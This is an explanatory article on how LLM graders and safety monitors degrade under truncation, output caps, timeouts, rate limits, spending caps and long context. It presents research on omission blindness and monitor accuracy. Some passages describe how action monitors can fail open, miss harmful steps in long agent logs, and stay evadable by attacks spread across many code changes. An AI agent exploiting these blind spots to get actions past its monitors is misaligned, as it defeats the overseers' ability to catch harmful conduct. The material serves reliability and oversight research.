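# How model-based graders behave under timeouts, truncation and compute limits

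## How a model-based grader works and which limits it meets

A model-based grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores or classifies the output of another AI system. Researchers also call it an LLM judge. LLMs are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use graders to mark free-form answers that a simple text comparison can't mark, to supply the reward signal for training new models, and to watch over AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software. A grader that reads an agent's actions to flag or block harmful ones is called a monitor.

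Every grader runs inside a harness, the software that builds the grader's prompt, calls the model, reads the reply and records a verdict, which is the label or score for one item. Limits on text length, reasoning, waiting time and money act at different points between the prompt and the verdict, and some leave more evidence than others.

### From rubric to label

Suppose a test asks a model to compare two loans and recommend the cheaper one. The answer runs to 800 words, with the recommendation in the last paragraph. The harness first joins the question, the answer and a rubric ("the answer must name loan B as the cheaper one") into a single prompt. *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, describes a typical template with slots for the question, the answer and the criterion, followed by instructions to reason step by step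 and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. By default, the grader sees only the original question and the final answer, but developers can change a setting to include the whole conversation.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes pointwise grading, in which the grader gives a single answer an absolute label or score, from pairwise grading, in which the prompt holds two answers to the same question and the grader picks the better one. In the sample prompts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a pointwise grader returns a whole number from 1 to 10, and a pairwise grader returns a code for the first answer, the second or a tie. Pairwise grading needs a longer prompt to fit both answers. Graders also tend to favour an answer for its position, so careful evaluators double the number of calls by running each pair in both orders and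 averaging the results, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does.

Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or some 400 tokens a page. The context window is the most tokens that a model can take in and produce in one call, and it is the first limit a grading call meets. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts everything toward it, including the model's own reasoning and reply:

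input tokens + reasoning tokens + visible output tokens ≤ context window

In mid-2026, Anthropic's larger models had context windows of one million tokens, while others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 200,000. The loan answer fits easily into either, but the log of an agent that has worked for hours may not. If the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error. To avoid this error, many developers have the harness shorten the material first, which is called truncation. The model then receives a valid prompt, so the API returns no error.

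Next, current models produce reasoning tokens before the visible reply. OpenAI puts their number at a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. One of the two controls on this reasoning is an effort setting, which on some OpenAI models runs from "none" to "max". It influences how much the model reasons without fixing a number of tokens. A grader on low effort still returns a complete and well-formed reply, but it reasons less before doing so.

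The second control is the output limit, which caps reasoning and visible text together. Generation stops when it reaches the cap. This may happen before the first visible word, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI's interface marks such a response as incomplete and gives the reason, so the harness can detect the cut if its developer wrote code to check. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. In a window of 200,000 tokens, that leaves 175,000 for the rubric, the question and the material to grade. But OpenAI also recommends output caps to save money and shorten the wait.

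Finally, code called a parser turns the grader's reply into a label. Inspect's parser uses the last grade in the text, so a "GRADE: C" that the grader only quotes earlier does not count. If the parser finds no grade, Inspect leaves the item unscored and does not query the grader again. Other harnesses assign a preset fallback score.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, write the whole call as three functions, one inside the other:

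verdict = Parse(Decode_B(Format_B(q, g, r)))

Here q is the question, g the reference answer, r the response under examination and B the token budget. Format builds the prompt, Decode generates at most B tokens, and Parse returns Correct, Incorrect or Undefined. The budget appears twice because a ten-token verdict needs a different prompt from a long reasoned one. The parser tries six patterns, from most to least reliable, starting with a verdict in a formatted box and ending with the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. This last pattern can recover verdicts from badly formatted replies, but it can also extract a label from a reply that never reached its conclusion.

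### Waiting time, traffic and money

The remaining limits apply to the call as a whole. A timeout is how long the harness waits before abandoning a call. The provider also sets time limits, and networks sometimes drop a connection that stays idle while the model reasons. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists separate errors for requests that time out, customers who send too much traffic and an overloaded service. Anthropic's client library, which most harnesses would use to call Claude, retries such failures twice by default, with a growing pause between attempts. A verdict from the third attempt looks the same as one from the first, but if the third attempt also fails, the harness has no reply to parse.

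Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. The smallest standard allowance for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests, two million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. If each grading prompt has 20,000 tokens and each reply has 2,000, the input allowance covers 100 calls a minute and the output allowance covers 200, so the run is limited to 100 calls a minute, far below the 4,000 that the request limit allows. Input that the provider has already cached, such as a long rubric repeated in every prompt, does not count towards the input limit. Bursts can exceed the request limit even when the average rate is within it, because Anthropic may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second. A harness that starts thousands of gradings at once will therefore have requests refused early on.

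Money sets the outermost limit. In the notation of Laddha and colleagues, grading N items costs

N × (α × input tokens + β × output tokens)

where α and β are the prices per token. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each call in the run above costs 6 cents, and 10,000 items cost $600. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a monthly spending cap of $500. The run would reach it after roughly 8,300 items, and the other 1,700 would get no verdict until the next month. The refusal has the same error type as an ordinary rate limit but lacks the header that tells the client how long to wait, so a harness that treats the two alike will go on retrying calls that cannot succeed. More often, probably, the budget acts before the run begins, when a developer chooses a cheaper model, a lower effort setting or a shorter excerpt in order to stay within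 it.

An oversized prompt, a timeout, a rate limit and an exhausted account all produce an error that a harness can record, but truncation by the harness and a low effort setting produce an ordinary reply with no error.

### Finished transcripts and pending actions

The effect of a limit depends on whether anything is waiting for the grader's verdict. Some monitors read transcripts after the agent has finished, perhaps overnight and in bulk. If a call times out, the harness can retry an hour later, send the transcript to a larger model or pass it to a person. Waiting time hardly matters here, but the length of the transcripts and the cost of reading them all still matter.

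Other monitors have to return a verdict before an action runs. If an agent proposes to delete a folder on a company server, for example, the software holds the command until the monitor approves it. Each second of reasoning delays the agent's work, and an agent may propose hundreds of actions in one task. Developers therefore have reason to set a short timeout, limit the monitor's reasoning and give it only the recent part of the log. Retries with growing pauses, which are harmless in an overnight review, may use up the available time. If no verdict arrives, the system must either fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which blocks it.

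### Graceful and silent degradation

When the prompt includes all 800 words of the loan answer, the grader finds the recommendation of loan B in the last paragraph and writes "GRADE: C". If the harness keeps only the first 400 words, the prompt includes interest calculations but no recommendation.

The grader may reply that the text breaks off before any recommendation and that it cannot give a grade. This is graceful degradation, in which the grader gets visibly worse under a limit, through an explicit abstention, a lower stated confidence or an error state. The grader may instead praise the careful calculations and finish with "GRADE: C" as before. This is silent degradation, in which the grader gets worse but the recorded verdict looks normal. A confident "GRADE: I", given because the answer recommends nothing, would be just as silent. The "C" happens to match the true label, but neither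 grade is based on the paragraph that decides the matter.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses "silent" in a similar sense, for graders that lack the knowledge to check an answer and give no sign of it. Limits can also degrade grading silently, and whether they do depends partly on the harness. A grader may write in its reasoning that the text seems incomplete and still end with a letter. If the harness stores only the letter, the warning is lost and the record shows no sign of the degradation. The default instructions in Inspect, UK AISI's software, offer no letter for "cannot tell". If a grader declines to grade, the parser therefore finds no grade, and Inspect files the item under "grader_failed", the same reason it uses for a garbled reply.

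### Four measures on ten items

Measuring a grader's degradation requires items with known true labels. The table shows a hypothetical grader's results on ten answers. It returns eight verdicts and abstains once, and one call times out.

| Answer | True label | Verdict | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | 90% |
| 2 | correct | correct | 90% |
| 3 | incorrect | incorrect | 90% |
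| 4 | incorrect | correct | 90% |
| 5 | correct | correct | 75% |
| 6 | correct | correct | 75% |
| 7 | incorrect | incorrect | 75% |
| 8 | correct | incorrect | 75% |
| 9 | incorrect | none (abstention) | – |
| 10 | correct | none (timeout) | – |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the verdict matches the true label:

accuracy = right verdicts / all items = 6/10 = 60%

Accuracy computed this way counts an abstention as a wrong answer, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out. It is also easy to confuse with the score of the model under test. UK AISI defines accuracy in Inspect as the percentage of scores that are correct, meaning the share of answers that the grader marked as correct. In the table, that share is five of the eight graded answers, or 62.5%, and it does not measure whether the grader was right.

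Coverage is the share of items on which the grader gives a verdict at all:

coverage = items with a verdict / all items = 8/10 = 80%

Error among accepted items is the share of those verdicts that are wrong:

error among accepted items = wrong verdicts / items with a verdict = 2/8 = 25%

Both measures come from selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the field to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between making errors and rejecting cases. The second measure is called "selective risk" in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) and "false discovery rate" in the work of Badshah and colleagues. Neither measure means much alone, since a grader that answers only the easiest tenth of the items can have an error rate of zero. A fair comparison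 of two graders measures their error rates at the same coverage.

Developers often set coverage with a confidence threshold, and the harness accepts only verdicts at or above it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) varies the threshold from 0 to 1 and records coverage and error at each setting. In the table, a threshold of 80% keeps answers 1 to 4. This halves coverage from 80% to 40% but leaves the error rate at 25%.

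The fault lies in the confidence figures, and calibration is the measure that exposes it. A grader is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual rate of being right, so that about nine in ten of its "90%" verdicts hold up. A common way to put a number on the mismatch is to sort the verdicts into groups by confidence and average the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

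calibration error = sum over groups of (group size / all verdicts) × |stated confidence − share right|

The grader in the table is right on three of its four "75%" verdicts, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is zero. It is also right on three of its four "90%" verdicts, where the gap is 15 percentage points. The calibration error is 4/8 × 0 + 4/8 × 15 = 7.5 points. Badshah and colleagues use "calibrating" a threshold to mean something different, which is choosing the cut-off on items with known labels so that the error among accepted verdicts stays below a target.

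Suppose a tighter limit makes the harness cut all ten answers in half. A grader that degrades gracefully might abstain on four more of them, so that coverage drops to 40% while one verdict in four is still wrong. A grader that degrades silently might still return eight verdicts, four of them wrong, so that coverage stays at 80% while the error rate doubles to 50%. Anyone can detect the drop in coverage by counting verdicts, but detecting the rise in error requires the true labels.

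## When the graded material is cut or too long to read well

The loan answer from the previous section recommends loan B in its last paragraph. A grader can miss that paragraph for three reasons. The harness may drop it while shortening the prompt, in which case a better harness could supply it. The model that wrote the answer may have reached its output limit before writing it. Or the prompt may be so long that the grader overlooks it, in which case a stronger grader or a shorter prompt would help.

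A classical result in statistics makes the difference precise. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies it to monitors that read a single transcript, but it holds for any grader of a single text:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items the grader flags and the share of good items it passes, so a coin toss scores 50%. TV is the total variation distance between good and bad items as they appear in the prompt. It is 0 if the two groups look exactly alike and 1 if no text could come from both.

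Suppose that complete loan answers always show whether they are right, so TV is 1 and a perfect grader is possible. If the harness removes the recommendation from 60% of both right and wrong answers, and the remaining text in those answers contains no clues, TV falls to 0.4 and the best possible score falls to 70%. A stronger model or longer reasoning cannot beat that score. In practice, the remaining text usually does contain clues, such as careful arithmetic, so a grader can often beat chance on cut answers without seeing the recommendation. An overlong prompt doesn't change TV, because all the text is still there, so any shortfall comes from the grader.

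### What goes missing at the start, the middle and the end

A cut at the start of a prompt tends to remove the instructions, the rubric and the question. In an agent's log, it removes the agent's early actions and the user's request, without which a monitor can't tell whether the user wanted the agent to delete a folder. A cut at the end removes the conclusion of an answer or the latest actions in a log. A cut in the middle leaves the task and the result, so the text may look complete even though the steps between them are missing. Those steps may be most of what a grader has to assess when it checks a proof or an agent's conduct.

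The effect of truncation depends largely on whether the harness cuts the answer or the whole prompt. If it shortens only the answer before inserting it into the template, the rubric and closing instructions remain, and the grader returns a grade as usual. If it builds the full prompt first and trims the end, it may remove the instruction to finish with a grade. The reply then probably contains no grade, so the parser fails and the truncation becomes noticeable. Trimming the end is especially harmful in pairwise grading because the second answer usually comes last, so the grader compares a complete answer with a fragment.

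Some evaluators deliberately choose which end of a long output to cut. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, asked models to explain cartoon captions in under 200 words and had GPT-4o check each explanation for one to three required points. Some models overran the limit, particularly those whose output included their reasoning, so the harness kept only the last 1,000 tokens of each output. This suits the format because the explanation normally follows the reasoning, but if a required point appears only early in a long output, the grader won't receive it and will mark it as missing. Narad and colleagues checked the grader against 300 human judgments and found that it agreed with 92% of them. However, the explanations in that check came from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it didn't cover R1-Zero or Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, the two models whose reasoning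 traces made the cut necessary.

### Which systems return an error and which cut silently

Hosted services mostly reject a prompt that does not fit in the context window, and Anthropic's API returns an error for every Claude model. If the prompt fits but the prompt and the requested maximum output together exceed the window, the API accepts the request for Claude 4.5 and newer models, and generation stops once the window is full. A 198,000-token grading prompt in a 200,000-token window leaves 2,000 tokens for the reasoning and the verdict together. A reply cut off this way has the stop reason "model_context_window_exceeded". For earlier models, the API rejected such requests by default, so a harness written for them may not check for this stop reason.

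OpenAI's API also returns an error by default when the input is too long. *Create a model response* describes a truncation setting with two values, "disabled" (the default) and "auto". With "auto", the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, so a monitor that receives an agent's log as a series of messages would lose the oldest ones. OpenAI's listed reasons for an incomplete response do not include a shortened input, so a harness that checks only for incomplete responses will not detect the missing messages.

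The meaning of "auto" has also changed. In OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, which documents an earlier version of the company's Java library, the setting drops items from the middle of the conversation. If an evaluation record gives the setting but no date, readers therefore can't tell which part the monitor didn't receive. The limit may also be lower than users expect. In March 2026 a user reported in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that "auto" shortened anything above roughly 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, although the models' context windows were far larger. This is one person's observation, but it is easy to test by comparing the number of tokens sent with the number of input tokens the API reports.

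Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, offers a more selective way to shorten prompts. According to Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, the "AUTO" setting splits the supplied documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the prompt fits. It never drops the last few messages of the chat, and the API returns an error if those alone are too long. This method probably suits question answering better than grading. A grader that checks an answer against its sources needs the passage that contradicts the answer, and a relevance ranking may drop it. The gaps can also fall anywhere in the documents, so the remaining text has no obvious sign of a cut.

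Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offer compaction, which shortens a long conversation instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's version, the server automatically summarises the earlier parts. A monitor given a compacted log may therefore have to judge the early actions from a summary, which may leave out the detail that would have raised suspicion.

Silent cuts are more common in software for running open models on one's own hardware, such as the popular program Ollama. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a chapter of an online course, explains that Ollama returns no error when a prompt exceeds the configured context window. It drops the oldest messages, keeps system messages where it can, and runs the model on what is left. According to the course, the only trace of this is in a debug log that is off by default.

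A user's report from October 2025, *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, does show a warning that the server cut a prompt of 4,339 tokens to 4,096. The two accounts may concern different steps, since the log lines come from different files of the program. Either way, the message goes to the server's log, so a harness that reads only the model's reply will miss it. The user had set a limit of 8,192 tokens in the application that called Ollama, but the server was still using its default of 4,096. The prompt was less than 6% too long, but by the user's account the cut removed the instruction and the model began to make things up.

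Users can raise the limit, but they have to know that they need to. The website Autodidacts reports that Ollama recommends 64,000 tokens for agents, a setting that may not run on an older laptop, and that silent truncation makes it hard to find the right value for a given task. Software between the harness and the model can add another limit. One connector in LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, keeps only the last 2,048 tokens of longer text by default. With a typical grading template, the rubric would be among the first parts removed.

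Developers who grade with Claude or GPT models on default settings will therefore usually find out when a prompt is too long. Those who run a small open grader on a local server may not, and researchers often use such graders because they are cheap.

### Prompts that fit and prompts that were cut

The best available comparison of complete and cut grading prompts comes from Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026). *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* uses their TRACE framework to test whether graders prefer the same code as the developers who asked for it. Developers had already chosen between the two alternatives in each of 500 pairs for each of three tasks: completing code in a file, answering a programming question in a chat, and editing code on instruction. For six of the 13 graders, all with limits between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, Mittal and colleagues report accuracy separately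 for prompts that fit and prompts that had to be cut.

They do not give the size of the two groups, but simple algebra recovers it. Overall accuracy is the average of the two group accuracies, weighted by size, so

share of prompts cut = (accuracy when it fits − overall accuracy) / (accuracy when it fits − accuracy when cut)

For Skywork Critic, an open grader with 70 billion parameters, the calculation for code completion is (49.37 − 48.6) / (49.37 − 31.82) = 0.044, or 22 of the 500 pairs. The table lists selected results, with group sizes calculated this way. The figure for Selene 1 Mini on completion is approximate because its published accuracies are not exactly consistent with each other.

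| Grader | Task | Token limit | Accuracy, prompt fits | Accuracy, prompt cut | Pairs cut (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | completion | 2,048 | 42.2% | 19.0% | about 120 |
| Atla Selene 1 | completion | 4,096 | 47.3% | 18.2% | 22 |
| Prometheus 2 | completion | 2,048 | 33.5% | 21.3% | 160 |
| Skywork Critic | completion | 4,096 | 49.4% | 31.8% | 22 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | completion | 3,000 | 54.6% | 100.0% | 68 |
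| Atla Selene 1 Mini | chat | 2,048 | 29.7% | 16.3% | 399 |
| Skywork Critic | chat | 4,096 | 52.1% | 51.1% | 237 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | chat | 3,000 | 46.2% | 53.8% | 474 |

Accuracy is lower for cut prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The drop for Selene 1 Mini on completion, from 42.2% to 19.0%, is among the largest. But the two columns hold different items. The cut prompts have longer files or answers, and those pairs may be harder to judge even when the grader gets the full text. A clean test would grade the same pairs twice, once whole and once cut. Some groups are also small. Selene 1 was right on 4 of 22 cut completion pairs and Skywork Critic on 7 of 22, so each figure has a standard error of eight to ten percentage points.

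Skywork Critic's result on chat is more solid because it compares 237 cut pairs with 263 complete ones. The difference is one point, so truncation evidently does not always hurt. Chat answers are long, and perhaps the first part is often enough to show which answer a developer will like.

Several scores in the table are far below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. This is probably because the graders were given each pair in both orders and got credit only if they picked the right answer both times. Guessing would then score 25%, and a grader that always picks the same position would score zero. A cut could push accuracy below 25% by making the grader favor one position. In the code-editing prompt, for instance, the two candidate edits come after the surrounding file. If a cut at the end removes most of the second edit, the grader may pick the first one in both orders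 and fail the pair. Mittal and colleagues do not state which end they cut, so this explanation is speculative.

The 100% cell probably reflects how the completion data was built, and it can't be a sign of skill. GRM-Gemma-2B, a small reward model that gives each answer a numerical score, was right on all 68 of the cut prompts but only 55% of the complete ones. To exclude developers who accept the first suggestion without looking at the other, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the developer chose the second. The right answer is therefore always the second, and a method that returns the same position every time scores either 100% or 0%.

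Truncation could produce such a constant choice if the file filled the whole limit and both completions were cut off. The reward model would then score two identical texts, and the tie-breaking rule would decide. But the rule as printed in the paper gives ties to the first answer, which would result in a score of 0%. The code may break ties the other way, or something else may have fixed the choice. In either case, the harness recorded 68 normal-looking verdicts, and only the implausible score suggests a problem. The other rise, on chat, is based on only 26 complete prompts.

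The limits in the table also seem to come from the set-up, not the models. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 8-billion-parameter Selene grader and Skywork Critic with 128,000-token context windows. If that is right, a different configuration would have avoided most of these cuts, but it would not have made the graders good, because even on prompts that fit they mostly fell short of the best grader for each task.

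### Answers that stopped at their own limit

When the answering model reaches its output limit before finishing, the grader sees everything the model wrote, but the answer is incomplete. A low score is appropriate if the model will face the same limit in use, but if the test is meant to measure what the model knows, the score also partly reflects the output limit.

Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran into this problem on a large scale in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*. Routing means sending each question to the cheapest model that can answer it, and developers need graded answers to identify that model. The study put 51,689 questions to four of Google's Gemma 4 models and had a separate instance of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model grade all 206,756 answers. The grader gave 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a partly correct or incomplete one, and 2 for a correct and complete one.

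Two of the six question sets are multiple-choice, so a program could also extract the chosen letter and compare it with the key. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the harness allowed 256 tokens per answer, and 65% of answers hit that limit. The grader gave the largest model full marks on 58.3% of the questions, although the model chose the right letter on 82.1% by exact match.

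Truncation does not seem to explain the whole gap of 24 points. The program found a letter in 94.6% of the largest model's MMLU answers, and the 82.1% leaves out the rest. Counting those as wrong lowers it to 77.7%, so missing letters explain only about four points and a gap of 19 remains. That remaining gap comes from answers that named a letter but did not get full marks. The grader probably penalised some of them because the explanation broke off in the middle, which is an effect of the limit. It may also have marked down correct answers for being terse. Garg and Sagtani attribute much of the gap to this second kind of disagreement, since the grader partly rewards fluent and well-structured reasoning while exact match depends only on the letter.

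The results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, are also evidence against a simple effect of truncation. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and 57% reached the limit. Yet the grader was too generous to the largest model, giving it full marks on 88.8% of the questions, compared with 83.3% by exact match. If the largest model's answers hit the limit about as often as the average, at least 46% of all its answers were both cut off and given full marks. That is four out of five of its cut answers, even though the rubric reserves full marks for complete answers.

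The results by model size are a third reason to doubt that cut answers were the main cause of the gap between the grader and exact match. On MMLU the gap was 11 points for the smallest model and 24 for the largest. But the smallest model more often failed to state a readable letter (12.4% of answers against 5.4%), and Garg and Sagtani attribute most of these failures to truncation. If truncation were the main cause, one would expect the smallest model to have the wider gap. Separate scores for cut and complete answers would settle the question, but the study reports only the totals. The grader also has the same weights as one of the four models it graded, so it is not independent.

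The grader's errors considerably affect routing. On MMLU, moving from the smallest to the largest model gains 15.9 points by the grader's scores but 28.9 by exact match, so a developer who relied on the grader would send too many of these questions to the small model. On MedQA, the grader overstates the gain, which is 50.7 points by its scores and 40.4 by exact match.

Another question set, ShareGPT, contains a plainer error. It consists of 16,318 real conversations with chatbots, and for each model about 50 of them overflowed the 4,096-token window. The responses were empty and received a score of 0, which looks the same in the data as a 0 for a bad answer.

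Garg and Sagtani recommend setting output limits high enough that fewer than 5% of answers reach them, and reporting the share that do. A harness could also pass the API's flag for an incomplete answer to the grader, or at least store it with the score.

### Text that fits but is too long to read well

A prompt can also be too long for a model to read well even when it fits easily within the context window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, and calls this "context rot". The software reports no error in this case because the prompt is within the length limit.

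ContextualJudgeBench shows the effect in graders at surprisingly short lengths. Xu and colleagues built the benchmark from 2,000 pairs of answers, and the grader has to check each pair against a source text. The source texts average about 1,000 tokens, and the longest have nearly 10,000. A verdict counts as correct only if the grader picks the better answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 20 graders, scored 55.3%.

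Xu and colleagues averaged the results of six strong graders, all with context windows of 128,000 tokens. When the source text was longer than 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 64% for the shortest answers and 21% for answers of more than 256 tokens. When the source text had at most 256 tokens, accuracy was 57% for the shortest answers and 58% for the longest. Accuracy was much lower when both the source and the answer were long than when only one of them was. Overall, answer length affected accuracy more than source length did.

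Part of this effect probably comes from graders' tendency to favour longer answers. In two of the benchmark's eight parts, the correct choice is the more concise of two otherwise equal answers. In the question-answering version, the worse answers average 281 tokens and the better ones 116, and even o1 was right on only 15.3% of pairs. Such pairs must be common among the long answers, so the fall to 21% reflects both this preference and poor reading. The benchmark also predates the current generation of models, so the exact figures will have changed.

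*The Oversight Gap* varies length but keeps the task the same, which makes its results easier to interpret. Xu's monitors protect an AI service with many customers. They read a session and decide whether a value the assistant states, such as a delivery address, comes from another customer's data. The right and wrong values are drawn at random from the same pool, so a single session contains no evidence either way. TV is therefore zero, and the monitors scored about 50% at every length, as the bound requires.

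To make the task solvable, Xu ran each request a second time with the other customer's data changed, showed the monitor both runs, and told it to block the session if the stated value differed between them. With this help, nine monitors averaged 90.0% on two-line sessions. The average was 86.3% on 16-turn agent sessions, where the value appears halfway through, among tool calls and their results.

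Xu then tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The average score declined smoothly as sessions grew longer, but no single monitor followed that pattern. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, both near-perfect on short sessions, lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions did not predict which monitors would fail. A developer who had validated Mistral-24B on short sessions would have had good reason to trust it, and it would have kept returning well-formed decisions to approve or block on long ones.

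The collapse occurred only in the condition with a second run and a rule, since accuracy in the other conditions was already lower. Xu also capped the monitors' replies at 40 tokens, enough for a decision but not for any reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning would have prevented the two monitors' failures. The sessions were synthetic, and the monitors were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. But frontier models from 2026 also miss harmful actions more often in very long agent transcripts than in short ones.

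With a larger window, the harness doesn't have to cut the log, but the monitor still has to find the few lines that matter. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks that an agent spreads over many code changes. Monitors that simply received more of the history remained easy to evade. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did much better, and combining it with other monitors cut the success rate of gradual attacks from 93% to 47%.

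## Why graders seldom notice that something is missing

When a harness cuts the loan answer in half and returns no error, the grader is the last check. It can abstain or report the problem only if it notices that text is missing. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it often won't, because language models are much better at checking the text they are given than at noticing omissions.

### Insertions and omissions in AbsenceBench

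*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models two copies of a document, one complete and one with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program that compares the two copies would solve all 4,302 test cases.

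The benchmark's score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed lines that really are missing) and recall R (the share of missing lines that the model lists):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that copies the whole document has perfect recall but poor precision, so it scores badly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 71.2%. GPT-4o scored 42.0%, and no model scored above 40% on pull requests.

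Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on the reverse task. They inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and pull requests, about as often as they had removed lines, and asked the models to find the added lines. On poems, the models scored nearly 99.5% on insertions, against an average of 45.5% on omissions. On pull requests, they scored at least 86.2% on insertions and an average of 32.0% on omissions. Part of this gap may arise because a sentence from a novel stands out in a block of code.

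The proposed explanation is attention, which nearly all current language models use to relate parts of a text to each other. For each token, the model computes a query, compares it with the key of each token it can attend to, and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens and therefore no keys, so the model can't attend to it.

To test this, Fu and colleagues marked each place where they had removed text with the placeholder "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of underscores also helped, though less. The results fit the attention hypothesis but don't prove it, because a marker would make the task easier whatever the mechanism. Reasoning gave a smaller gain, raising Claude's score by 2.7 points and Gemini's by 7.6, and used an average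 of 8,000 extra tokens.

These models date from early 2025 or before and still top the ranking on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, so it is unclear how well models from 2026 would do.

As Fu and colleagues point out, even a high score on their benchmark would not show that a model can notice gaps in ordinary grading, because the benchmark supplies the complete document for comparison. A grader normally has only the truncated answer.

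Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same asymmetry without a complete copy. They planted errors in answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that many graders rely on, and had models review them. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, detection was 30 percentage points for wrongly included answers and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points are not clearly different from zero. A reviewer can check each answer on the list, but it has to think of a missing one itself. Chen and colleagues limit this result to the review set-up they used.

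### Clinical notes with one fact removed

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of omissions in grading, measured whether graders detect omissions in clinical notes drafted by AI scribes. Many doctors use these scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the scribes' errors. The standard automatic check is a grader that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

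Fox and colleagues extracted a list of facts from each transcript, repaired a clinician's note to match it, and then made a copy of the repaired note with exactly one error. Of the 495 pairs they evaluated, the copy lacks a fact in 293, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and has an added or altered statement in 202. Removing a fact completely was often difficult because 32% of the facts in the notes appeared more than once. They therefore sorted the omissions by how much of the fact remained in the copy. Nothing remained in 150 pairs, a fragment remained in 86, and a full restatement remained elsewhere in the note in 57.

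The eight grader designs combine three choices. The grader is told to check either only whether the transcript supports everything in the note, or also whether the note leaves out anything important. It answers with yes or no, or with a score from 0 to 10. The harness uses either a single reply or a combination of eight. All eight designs used the same GPT model without reasoning and with a cap of 1,024 output tokens. Fox and colleagues chose these settings to reflect the cost and speed that evaluators accept in practice.

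The main measure is paired discrimination, which compares the grader's score for the flawed note with its score for the clean one:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best design on omissions asked about completeness, used the 0–10 scale and combined eight replies. It scored 0.69 when no trace of the omitted fact remained, but only 0.53 when a restatement of it did.

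Even these figures overstate how well graders detect omissions in practice, because nobody has a clean copy to compare with. On single notes, the same design flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The two yes/no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs with a second grader model, from the Gemini family, and found the same asymmetry. The model scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. With this model, one of the designs flagged about 20% of incomplete notes at a false-alarm rate below 4%, so detection on single notes depends on the model. It may also depend on reasoning, which users can't switch off in that model. Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. In an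 earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Remedies that did not help

Most of the obvious fixes made the graders stricter or more lenient without making them much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Asking about completeness raised both detections and false alarms, and switching from yes/no answers to scores lowered both. Each of these changes improved paired discrimination by about 0.05 on average, and combining eight replies improved it by about 0.04.

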